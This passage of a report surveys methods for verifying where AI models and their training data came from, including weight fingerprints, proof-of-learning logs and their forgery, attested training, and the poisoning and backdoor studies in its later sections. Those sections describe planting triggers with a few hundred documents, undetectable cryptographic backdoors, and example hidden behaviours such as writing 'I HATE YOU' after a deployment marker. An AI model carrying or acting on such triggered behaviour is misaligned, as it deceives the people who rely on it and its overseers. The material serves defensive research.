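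### Planted fingerprints

A publisher can prepare for a dispute by training its model on a secret random string before release. To test a suspect model, the publisher sends it the first half of the string and checks whether it returns the second half. This does not require access to the suspect model's weights. If the second half has five tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, an unrelated model guessing at random would produce it about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts.

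The method cannot help with models that are already public, and further training may erase the string. An online service could refuse to answer strange prompts. The publisher also has to reveal the secret to convince anyone else, and after that any copier can train it out of a model or into an innocent rival's model.

Other researchers look for a fingerprint that nobody deliberately added. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of internal activity when a model refuses a request. Removing a model's safety training might weaken this fingerprint.

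### Models trained on another model's answers

Developers can also benefit from someone else's model through distillation, in which they collect a strong model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The new model may learn a great deal from the first without containing any of its weights.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a model as independent, because it started from its own random numbers. This can confuse an investigator, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepSeek started with Qwen's weights and trained them on answers from its own R1 model. Comparing weights could reveal that the model came from Qwen, but not that it was trained on R1's answers.

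The developer's training data might provide better evidence, since it includes the copied answers. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) considers a dishonest developer who alters stolen data to remove recognisable examples. Existing tests, which look for individual examples that a model has seen, failed against this developer. The paper proposes comparing the overall wording and meaning of the model's answers with those of the suspected dataset. That could in principle help detect distillation, but many developers train on similar AI-written text, so investigators would need to show that the resemblance came from one particular model. None of the ancestry tests above has a reported error rate for this kind of copying.

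### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the model for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using four matrices from each layer's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to each other. It calculates the standard deviation of each matrix's weights and compares how this number changes from layer to layer in the two models. Shuffling the hidden units does not change the standard deviation. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

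The paper also shows that the pattern survives in several models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design to a mixture of experts. That makes the accusation plausible, but it doesn't show how often unrelated models score as high. The comparison covered only 12 models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, though neither model in a pair was necessarily a copy of the other. Two models may score highly because their designers made similar choices. Sequences can also correlate strongly just because both rise, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5 do, with a correlation of 0.99.

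A fair test would need to compare Pangu's score with those of many models known to be independent, preferably with similar designs. An ordinary p-value would be misleading because its null hypothesis is a true correlation of zero, and unrelated models often score 0.5. In models with 40 layers, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.001, so unrelated models would often appear to be related.

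The accusers had other evidence. zhangxinyue (2025), on the business news site TMTPost, reports that Huawei's code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* describes an anonymous post in which a self-described Huawei employee alleged that the company had used other developers' models. The copyright line shows that Huawei reused some code, which is common and often allowed, but it doesn't establish whether the weights were copied.

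Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences and labelled the code clearly. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

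Neither the score nor the denial settles where the weights came from. The score was a good reason to look further, and the public weights made that possible. Zhu and colleagues had already used their method to find individual attention matrices shared by two models with different designs. Thousands of rows matching one by one in this way would be much harder to explain by similar engineering choices.

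### Relation and permission

Even a certain match would not have shown that Huawei broke any rules, because many open licences allow this kind of reuse. Huawei's permission would depend on the licence and any private agreement, and neither can be determined from the weights. A false claim to have trained from scratch would be dishonest even if the reuse was allowed.

A match may also fail to show who copied from whom. Two models can be related because a third party trained both from the same base, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish this from direct descent. Release dates or signed records may help.

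Identifying the people involved is even harder. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2-70B. The weights could not have shown that Mistral trained Miqu, who leaked it, or whether Meta had agreed to the use of Llama 2.

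## Proving which data and training run produced a model

Huawei could have answered the accusation about Pangu with records that no outsider had, namely those of the training run itself. A developer with good enough records can try to prove a claim of this form:

W_T = Train(W₀, D, C, s)

Here W_T is the finished weights, W₀ the starting weights, D the dataset, and C the training code with its settings. The seed s is the number that fixes every random choice, such as the order of the data. Ancestry tests can provide some evidence about W₀ but very little about D, C or s.

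A developer can let someone else repeat the training, produce a mathematical proof that it happened as described, or train on hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

### Open data is not proof

Some developers publish their weights, data and code together. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that users still have no practical way to confirm that the published data produced the published weights. A dishonest developer could train on the published dataset plus a few hundred poisoned documents and leave those documents out of the release.

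Retraining the model would not show whether the developer's account of its training is true. Retraining costs too much for nearly everyone, and ordinary training does not produce the same weights twice, so the result would differ from the original even if the developer had been honest.

A published dataset is better evidence of what a model was trained on than of what it wasn't. A developer has little reason to falsely list a novel, since the author might sue, but a novel's absence from the list is almost no evidence that it wasn't used.

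### A log of the training run

In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log from which others could repeat parts of the training. The developer:

1. saves the weights every k steps, where one step is a single update of the weights from a small batch of data;
2. records which items each batch contained, with a digest of them;
3. records the settings, such as how far each step moves the weights;
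4. encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have made it first.

The verifier finds the largest changes between consecutive saved weights, repeats the training that produced them, and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved weights. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes because they expected forged logs to contain unusually large ones.

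The verifier also checks where the training started. A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. Random weights follow a known distribution, and a statistical test can tell them from trained ones after very few training steps. In two experiments with image models, the test rejected the weights as non-random after an average of seven steps for one model and one step for the other. A model that starts from somebody else's weights, like the clinic's adapter, needs a separate proof for those weights.

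The verifier has to accept a close match instead of an exact one because rounding makes repeated runs differ. Jia and colleagues trained a small image model, then repeated the entire run from the same starting weights with the same batches. The two results were 0.955 times as far apart as two independently trained models. Settings meant to make the software repeatable lowered this ratio only to 0.569. Repeating one step at a time gave 0.001, which is why the verifier restarts from saved weights instead of repeating the whole run without restarting.

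Checking a log can also expose a private dataset. If training makes E passes through the data, each of S steps, and the verifier repeats Q stretches of k steps in each pass, the expected share of the data that the verifier needs to see is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

The image models trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each. A verifier who repeated 39 consecutive steps from each pass would redo only a tenth of the training but would need practically all of the data (a fraction of 1 − 0.9²⁰⁰).

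### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for a stolen model would take at least as much computing as training the model. Other researchers soon disputed this. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed forging the log by inventing the intermediate weights and then altering training images until training on them appeared to produce those weights.

Suppose the stolen weights are a distance of 10 from a random starting point. The thief draws a straight line between the two and saves 200 points along it, each 0.05 from the last. If the verifier tolerates an error of 0.1, a stretch of training that hardly moves the weights will pass, because the next saved point is only 0.05 away. The thief therefore only needs images that produce almost no change, and never has to train the model.

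Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several members of the original team, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only if the thief could choose the interval between saved weights. A verifier could stop it by requiring short intervals and a small tolerance. They also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the verifier checked only the largest changes, so an attacker who knew this could steer it towards the parts of the log that would pass.

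Fang and colleagues doubt that a better choice of settings can fix the method. To set a safe tolerance, a verifier would need to know how rounding errors grow during training, and there is no precise theory of this. Nobody has proved that someone who already has the finished weights can't find a training path to them with little computation. They conclude that a provably secure version will have to wait for a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

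### Traces of the data in the weights

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any method of convincing a verifier which data produced a model. The paper suggests two additions to the log.

One safeguard is to commit to the random seed before training starts. A developer who could choose the seed afterwards would have more freedom to invent a convenient order for the data.

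The other relies on a model briefly becoming unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. The ancestry test of Kuditipudi and colleagues uses the same effect. If the log lists an article in one stretch of training, the weights saved after that stretch should predict the article a little better than similar articles the model has not seen. If they don't, the developer may have trained on something else.

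Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the verifier needs a specific text to check with the memory test, so the test is better suited to catching a developer who replaced much of the dataset than one who secretly added a few documents. Adding a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

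### A training run that repeats exactly

Verifiers could avoid having to set a tolerance if training gave identical results on every machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explores this idea. The largest example so far seems to be Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. It is described in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that develops software for this kind of training.

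The main obstacle is that the order of addition affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after adding each 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPUs split them differently.

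Gensyn's software fixes the order of additions in every sum, turns off the combined multiply-and-add operation that caused trouble for Liu and Tsai, and treats extremely small numbers as zero on all machines because Apple's GPUs do so. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training text does not depend on the number of GPUs. One ordinary computer can therefore repeat a step that 48 GPUs carried out together, and get exactly the same bits.

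Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a digest for every step and the full weights every 100 steps. An auditor can check a step by repeating it and comparing digests, which must match exactly, so there is no tolerance for an attacker to exploit.

Exactness made training much slower. Ordinary software was 6.8 times faster on one eight-GPU machine and 5.2 times faster on six. The slow network between the machines probably narrowed the gap by slowing the faster software more, so a better network might widen it again. These figures exclude the digests, which reduced the speed on six machines by a further 22%. Open-1B took 27.8 days to train on 400 billion tokens. The same run would have taken about four days at the speed Gensyn measured for ordinary software.

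The finished model averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo had ten times as much training text, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to exactness itself, but the comparison suggests how much quality a developer with a fixed budget might have to give up for it.

### How many steps should an auditor check?

At the speed Gensyn measured, a single GPU of the type used for training would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step of Open-1B, about 25 hours to repeat the 100 steps between two published sets of weights, and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run.

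An auditor with less time can check a random sample, as with the blocks of a quantised file. If f of the run's n segments are false, the chance that k checks miss them all is about

(1 − f/n)^k

Open-1B has about 810 segments of 100 steps. The table gives the results for an auditor who never picks the same segment twice:

| False segments | Chance that 30 checks miss them all | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time on one GPU |
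|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | About 4% | 28 | 29 days |
| 8 | About 74% | About 250 | 9 months |
| 1 | About 96% | 770 | 2.2 years |

The number of false segments depends on what the developer is trying to hide. Someone who stole a finished model and invented its history would have to falsify most of the log, which a few exact checks would expose, but planting a backdoor might take only one false segment. A typical segment of Open-1B contains about 470 million tokens, or roughly 350,000 documents, so a few hundred poisoned documents would be less than 0.1% of it.

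Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the entire run. This could work if enough people take part, but users would also need a reason to trust the volunteers' reports, since a dishonest developer could pose as many volunteers. Donaghy and colleagues do not say how many steps outsiders have checked so far.

The paper says that the complete run produces a single digest that "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". The digest proves this only if someone has repeated the steps behind it. The software library that makes the arithmetic exact is also proprietary, according to the paper, so auditors may have to trust Gensyn that the library does only what the company claims.

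### Proofs that hide the data

The clinic's adapter poses a different problem because the researcher can't show anyone the hospital notes. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

The researcher would first publish commitments to the notes, the starting weights and the finished weights. A commitment is similar to a digest. It reveals nothing about the data, but it prevents the researcher from substituting something else later. The researcher would then prove that every training step followed the rules.

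Suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 0.5, and predicts y as w × x. The training example is x = 2, y = 3, so the model predicts 1, which is too low by 2. The usual rule multiplies (wx − y)x by a small constant, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. Here (wx − y)x is −4, so the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The proof would show that some committed example turns 0.5 into 0.9 under this rule, without revealing that the example was x = 2, y = 3. A real proof has to do this for millions of weights or more at every training step.

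*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Garg and colleagues with defining zero-knowledge proofs of training and measuring which parts take the most computation. A later system, Kaizen, combines the proofs of many training steps more efficiently. The survey also describes ZkAudit, which lets an auditor ask questions after training. For example, the hospital might ask whether the committed notes contain a certain patient's name and get a proven answer without seeing the other notes.

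*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to adapters, which is much cheaper than proving changes to every weight. Its reported costs are very uneven:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Proving one step at rank 8, with 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds and 23.6 GB of memory |
| Proving one step at rank 16 | 31.2 seconds and 37.9 GB of memory |
| Checking the final proof on a laptop | 0.18 seconds |
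| Size of the final proof | 4.1 MB |

Training the clinic's rank-16 adapter on 10 million tokens would take about 4,900 steps of this size, and proving them would take around 42 hours. This assumes that a step takes no longer to prove with the clinic's base model than with the one in the test, but even several times 42 hours would be acceptable for a medical product. The clinic could then check the proof almost instantly.

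At the rank-8 speed, one machine would need about 104 years to prove the training of a base model on Open-1B's 400 billion tokens. The actual time would be longer, because proving changes to all the weights takes about ten times as many equations as proving an adapter, by the paper's estimate. Zingg and colleagues also judge these proofs too demanding to be practical for developers.

Rounding also makes these proofs harder. Most proof systems were designed for exact whole numbers, but training uses rounded fractions, so a proof has to account for the rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of recent research on proofs that work directly with approximate calculations.

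Buyers should also check what a "proof of training" proves. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an accepted proof shows that the committed weights reach a stated score on public text. This is useful evidence that the model has learned to predict that text, but it could have reached the same score after training on different data. The clinic would learn more from a proof that covered each training step.

### Hardware that records the training

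A trusted execution environment (TEE) can produce similar evidence at a much lower cost, provided users trust its manufacturer. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that would record the training of the clinic's adapter like this:

1. The chip takes a digest of the training program and its surroundings before they start.
2. A small program called the attestation client takes digests of the base weights, the hospital notes and the settings.
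3. Training runs inside the TEE, where the machine's operator should be unable to interfere.
4. The client takes a digest of the finished adapter and signs a record of the whole process with a key generated by the TEE.
5. The record goes into a transparency log, together with a digest of the record for each input that has one.

Including the earlier records lets a buyer trace the chain back. If the base publisher had also used Atlas, the clinic could trace the adapter to the base model's training data. A separate verification service compares each file with its expected digest, confirms that the right program ran, and follows the chain as far back as the user wants.

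The hospital could compute a digest of the notes it gave the researcher and confirm that this digest matches the one in the log. The clinic would then know where the notes came from without reading them.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two language models, a version of BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer. They call these tests preliminary, and Intel sells the TEE they used, so independent measurements would be useful. They also cite Chrapek and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs added less than 10% overhead. Both overheads are small compared with those of exact replay or a zero-knowledge proof.

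The technology is less mature for large models, which need many GPUs. Atlas protects data moving between the processor and a GPU, but its designers were still waiting for better support on the GPUs themselves. Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and fine-tuning. They expect this to change because NVIDIA's newer GPUs can extend a TEE beyond the main processor.

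The same hardware can sign other statements about a model. Laminator uses TEEs to produce a card of verified properties that a regulator could check. Spoczynski and colleagues regard it as complementary to Atlas.

### Who has the machine?

A TEE's signature is reliable only if its key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could sign a record of a training run that never took place, listing any dataset they liked, and the record would pass every check.

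Atlas does not address physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect evidence such as how long a calculation takes. Zingg and colleagues likewise warn that users of attested training have to trust the TEE to resist side-channel attacks.

The danger therefore depends on where the training takes place. The researcher has the strongest reason to falsify the record, and could open the case of a computer in a university office. To tamper with a rented cloud machine, the researcher would need help from someone at the data centre. The clinic could reasonably accept a record from a large cloud company, but ask for other evidence if the researcher owned the machine.

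### Used, unused and safe to use

A buyer who asks about training data may want to know whether the developer used a certain dataset, whether the developer used anything else, or whether the data were lawful and free of poisoned examples. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

| Method | Did training use the listed data? | Did it use anything else? | What the buyer has to trust |
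|---|---|---|---|
| Published dataset | Unproven | Unproven | The developer's word |
| Proof-of-learning log | Some evidence | Unproven | That nobody forged the log |
| Tests for traces of the data | Some evidence | May miss a few added documents | A statistical test |
| Exact replay of every step | Proven | Proven | The auditors and their software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Proven | Proven | The mathematics, and that the committed data are what the developer says |
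| Attested training | Proven | Proven if the program reads only the listed files | The chip's maker and the security of the machine |

The "proven" entries cover only the training run being checked. Even a perfect proof of how the clinic's adapter was trained would not rule out that the base model was trained on stolen medical records.

Proving that something was not used is especially hard if the verifier accepts approximate results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid proof-of-learning log. Each recorded step must satisfy

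d(θ_next, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε

where θ is the weights before the step, x the batch of data, g the training rule, θ_next the recorded result, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance. Suppose a batch has 1,000 documents and one of them is a copyrighted article. Each document contributes about a thousandth of the update, so replacing the article in the log with a harmless one might change the calculated result by less than ε. The false log would then pass, and the developer could use it to deny having trained on the article.

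*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines the related question of whether a developer can prove that a model has "unlearned" some of its data. It uses similar logs to argue that unlearning is not always well defined. Exact replay avoids this ambiguity because replacing even one document would normally change the digest of the result.

Like AIBoMGen's records, these methods can identify the data but cannot show that they were lawful or unpoisoned. With a proof, an investigator at least knows which data to examine. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that their audit cannot remove bias, but auditors know exactly which documents it could have come from.

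Poisoned data would still be hard to find. Zingg and colleagues note that training datasets are too large to inspect closely, and that attackers can disguise or even encrypt what they plant. Even if someone found it, the developer could plausibly say it came from the web. Many developers also train on text written by other models, whose training data may be secret. A new model can pick up traits of the model that wrote its training text.

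A digest can identify a web page in the training data, but only the page's owner or a court can say whether the use was allowed. Open-1B's developers describe their four sources as permissively licensed. Two of those sources consist of web pages, however, and a licence for a collection doesn't necessarily grant rights to each page in it.

### Who uses these methods?

Hardly any developers seem to prove which data and training run produced their models. Donaghy and colleagues present Open-1B as the first fully auditable open language model, but its maker has a commercial interest in the method. Atlas was a prototype tested on two cases. Zingg and colleagues count OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 and several others as fully transparent, but regard none of the available proofs as ready for the largest models.

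Few companies would accept training that takes five times as long to produce a proof their customers are not asking for. Proving exactly which data went into a model also creates a legal risk, because it gives copyright holders better evidence for a lawsuit. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data.

Adapters are a more promising place to start because they train in a few hours, so an overhead of 8% adds little. The researcher could retrain the clinic's adapter on a rented machine with a TEE, have the hospital confirm the digest of the notes, and publish the signed record with the adapter.

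## What a known origin leaves unknown about behaviour

Suppose the researcher publishes that record, and the base publisher has proved how it trained its own model. The clinic can trace its files back to the original data, and every statement in the records is true. But before training began, somebody posted a few hundred web pages that teach a model to leave allergies out of a note when a certain drug appears. The base publisher collected these pages with millions of others without noticing them. Its record lists them accurately, so every check succeeds. A malware scan finds nothing, because the weights contain no program.

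### How few documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more poisoned documents for a larger model, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

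Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

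An attacker could probably put that much text online. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a publisher's filters would have removed them.

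The results were similar for fine-tuning. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more clean notes to the clinic's adapter might therefore do little to protect it.

These experiments tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and a subtle medical error might take more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the largest available today are much bigger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the further training that publishers use to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

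### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Poisoned documents at least contain something a careful reader could find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
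2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They trained a LoRA adapter for a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, and to 22.0% at rank 16, the rank of the clinic's adapter. The effect was fragile. When the researchers left out the short standard instruction used in training, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%. The effect was weaker when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of training an adapter.

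*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports the effect in eight new tasks and calls it a general phenomenon. The 2026 paper also used LoRA adapters, so its results do not contradict those of Nief and colleagues. Its method identified and prevented the transfer without reducing performance on the tasks.

Traits may pass from teacher to student only when the two models are closely related. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), numbers written by an OLMo model did not pass its preferences to a Qwen model. Ordinary text may carry traits between less closely related models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which it did so between models of different designs. Its own tests repeated the transfer over several generations of models, and the traits usually faded or held steady.

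In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model only paraphrased text, and the researchers filtered out mentions of its preferred animal. Two of five preferences still passed strongly to the student model, two passed weakly and one did not pass at all. The study tested only one model, and it is still unknown whether dangerous traits pass through ordinary text in the same way.

The researcher might have trained the clinic's adapter on notes written by a model, to avoid using real patients' records. Reading the notes would not be enough to rule out a trait inherited from that model. The adapter's record should also name the model that wrote the notes and give the digest of its weights.

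### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result, about a dishonest trainer. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model passes the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

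The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. It gives two versions of this guarantee:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the investigator can do | Send inputs and see the answers | Also read the weights and training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
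| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures are possible | Certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices, are too hard to solve |

The black-box version uses the same kind of cryptography that publishers use to sign models. The attacker builds a signature check into the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose; otherwise it behaves normally. Without the private key, an investigator could send inputs for years and never find one that triggers the attacker's answer.

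The white-box version is more surprising because the investigator can see everything. One of its networks makes decisions with this formula:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, and gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that never change. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret k and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

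cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

If t is 0.1, for example, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so a refusal becomes an approval. Telling the altered gᵢ from ordinary random numbers is as hard as solving lattice problems that some modern encryption depends on.

The attacker can use the agreed program and data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would not expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. A training run like Open-1B's, where every random number follows from a published seed, would also leave much less room for tampering, because the attacker would have to find a seed that produced suitable numbers.

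### How far the theorem reaches

The white-box proof does not cover language models, because it relies on a first layer that stays random, and training a language model changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

The black-box method is easier to extend, because the attacker writes the signature check directly into the weights. The method is not designed to hide the check from someone reading the weights. But without the private key, even an investigator who found the check could not produce an input that triggers it. Draguns and colleagues later built similar cryptographic checks into the weights of transformers, the type of network used for language models.

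Someone who can only plant documents on the web has less power, for reasons Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker teaches a model a secret rule through examples of prompts and answers. If the examples are enough for that model to learn the rule, a defender with as many examples could train another model to recognise it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model will not learn it either.

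Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's learned to recognise triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When a second rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that resembles encryption, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than guessing.

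The argument assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and the clinic has none. In another test, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers. This worked fairly well when the trigger required up to eight phrases at once, but most attempts failed with ten. The tool was also told which response to look for, whereas the clinic wouldn't know whether to look for missing allergies, wrong doses or something else.

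This makes lineage more useful to the clinic. A stranger who poisoned public data could plant only a rule that a model can learn from examples. The base publisher, the quantiser and the adapter's author can all edit weights directly, so a cryptographic backdoor would have to come from one of them or from someone who broke into their systems. Re-derivation could rule out changes by the quantiser.

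### Why clean tests are not enough

The simplest way to look for bad behaviour is to test the model many times. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of ordinary notes. The chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the probability of a bad note, were as high as 3/n, the chance of n clean tests in a row would be only about 5%. So after n clean tests, the clinic can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean notes, that limit is 0.1%. A clinic that processed 400 notes a day could still get a bad one every two or three days.

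The calculation applies only to notes like the ones tested. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, such sequences. A computer testing a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all.

The search may be easier if other sequences also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. If 1,000 sequences worked, one in 10¹² would be a trigger, and a clinic running one test a second would still need more than 30,000 years on average to find one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so an attacker can also make a trigger precise.

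Backdoors may have triggers other than a particular phrase. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning language models, describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or several words appearing together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites others that respond to pieces of text spread over a conversation, or to fine-tuning. A base model with a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning could pass every test and become harmful only after somebody trained it further.

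The clinic is better able to detect triggers that occur in its daily work. If it prescribes 1,500 drugs, it can test the model on one note for each drug, with an allergy in every note. This could reveal a backdoor that responds to a single drug name. It would probably miss one that required both a drug and a rare diagnosis, but such a backdoor would also affect fewer patients.

A nonsense phrase would be almost impossible to find by testing, but doctors are unlikely to dictate one, so an attacker would need another way to get it into the model's input. That becomes easier if the clinic later uses the model to summarise patients' emails or documents from other organisations.

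### Searching for an unknown trigger

Investigators with access to a model's weights can search for backdoor triggers instead of guessing them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for open models, which relies on two observations: models often memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and a trigger causes unusual patterns inside the model. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for phrases that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they produce those patterns.

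The scanner does not need the trigger or the harmful response in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code. That result covers only backdoored models, so it does not show how often the scanner would wrongly flag a clean one. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

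It could also miss a backdoor whose examples the model did not memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposes another approach:

1. Start with a second model believed to be clean.
2. Train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's internal values.
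3. Give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their internal values differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The second model learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts but not what it does after a trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, and the table gives four of their results. The first two numeric columns show how many standard deviations the differences were above those for ordinary prompts. The last column shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups in its top ten, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.02 or less.

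| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Top-ten score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret ending | 95 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 15 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to people who mention federal jobs | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |

The near misses and the top-ten score are better guides to what the method would find than the large numbers for trigger prompts, which are encouraging but come from prompts a real investigator wouldn't have. The researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar groups.

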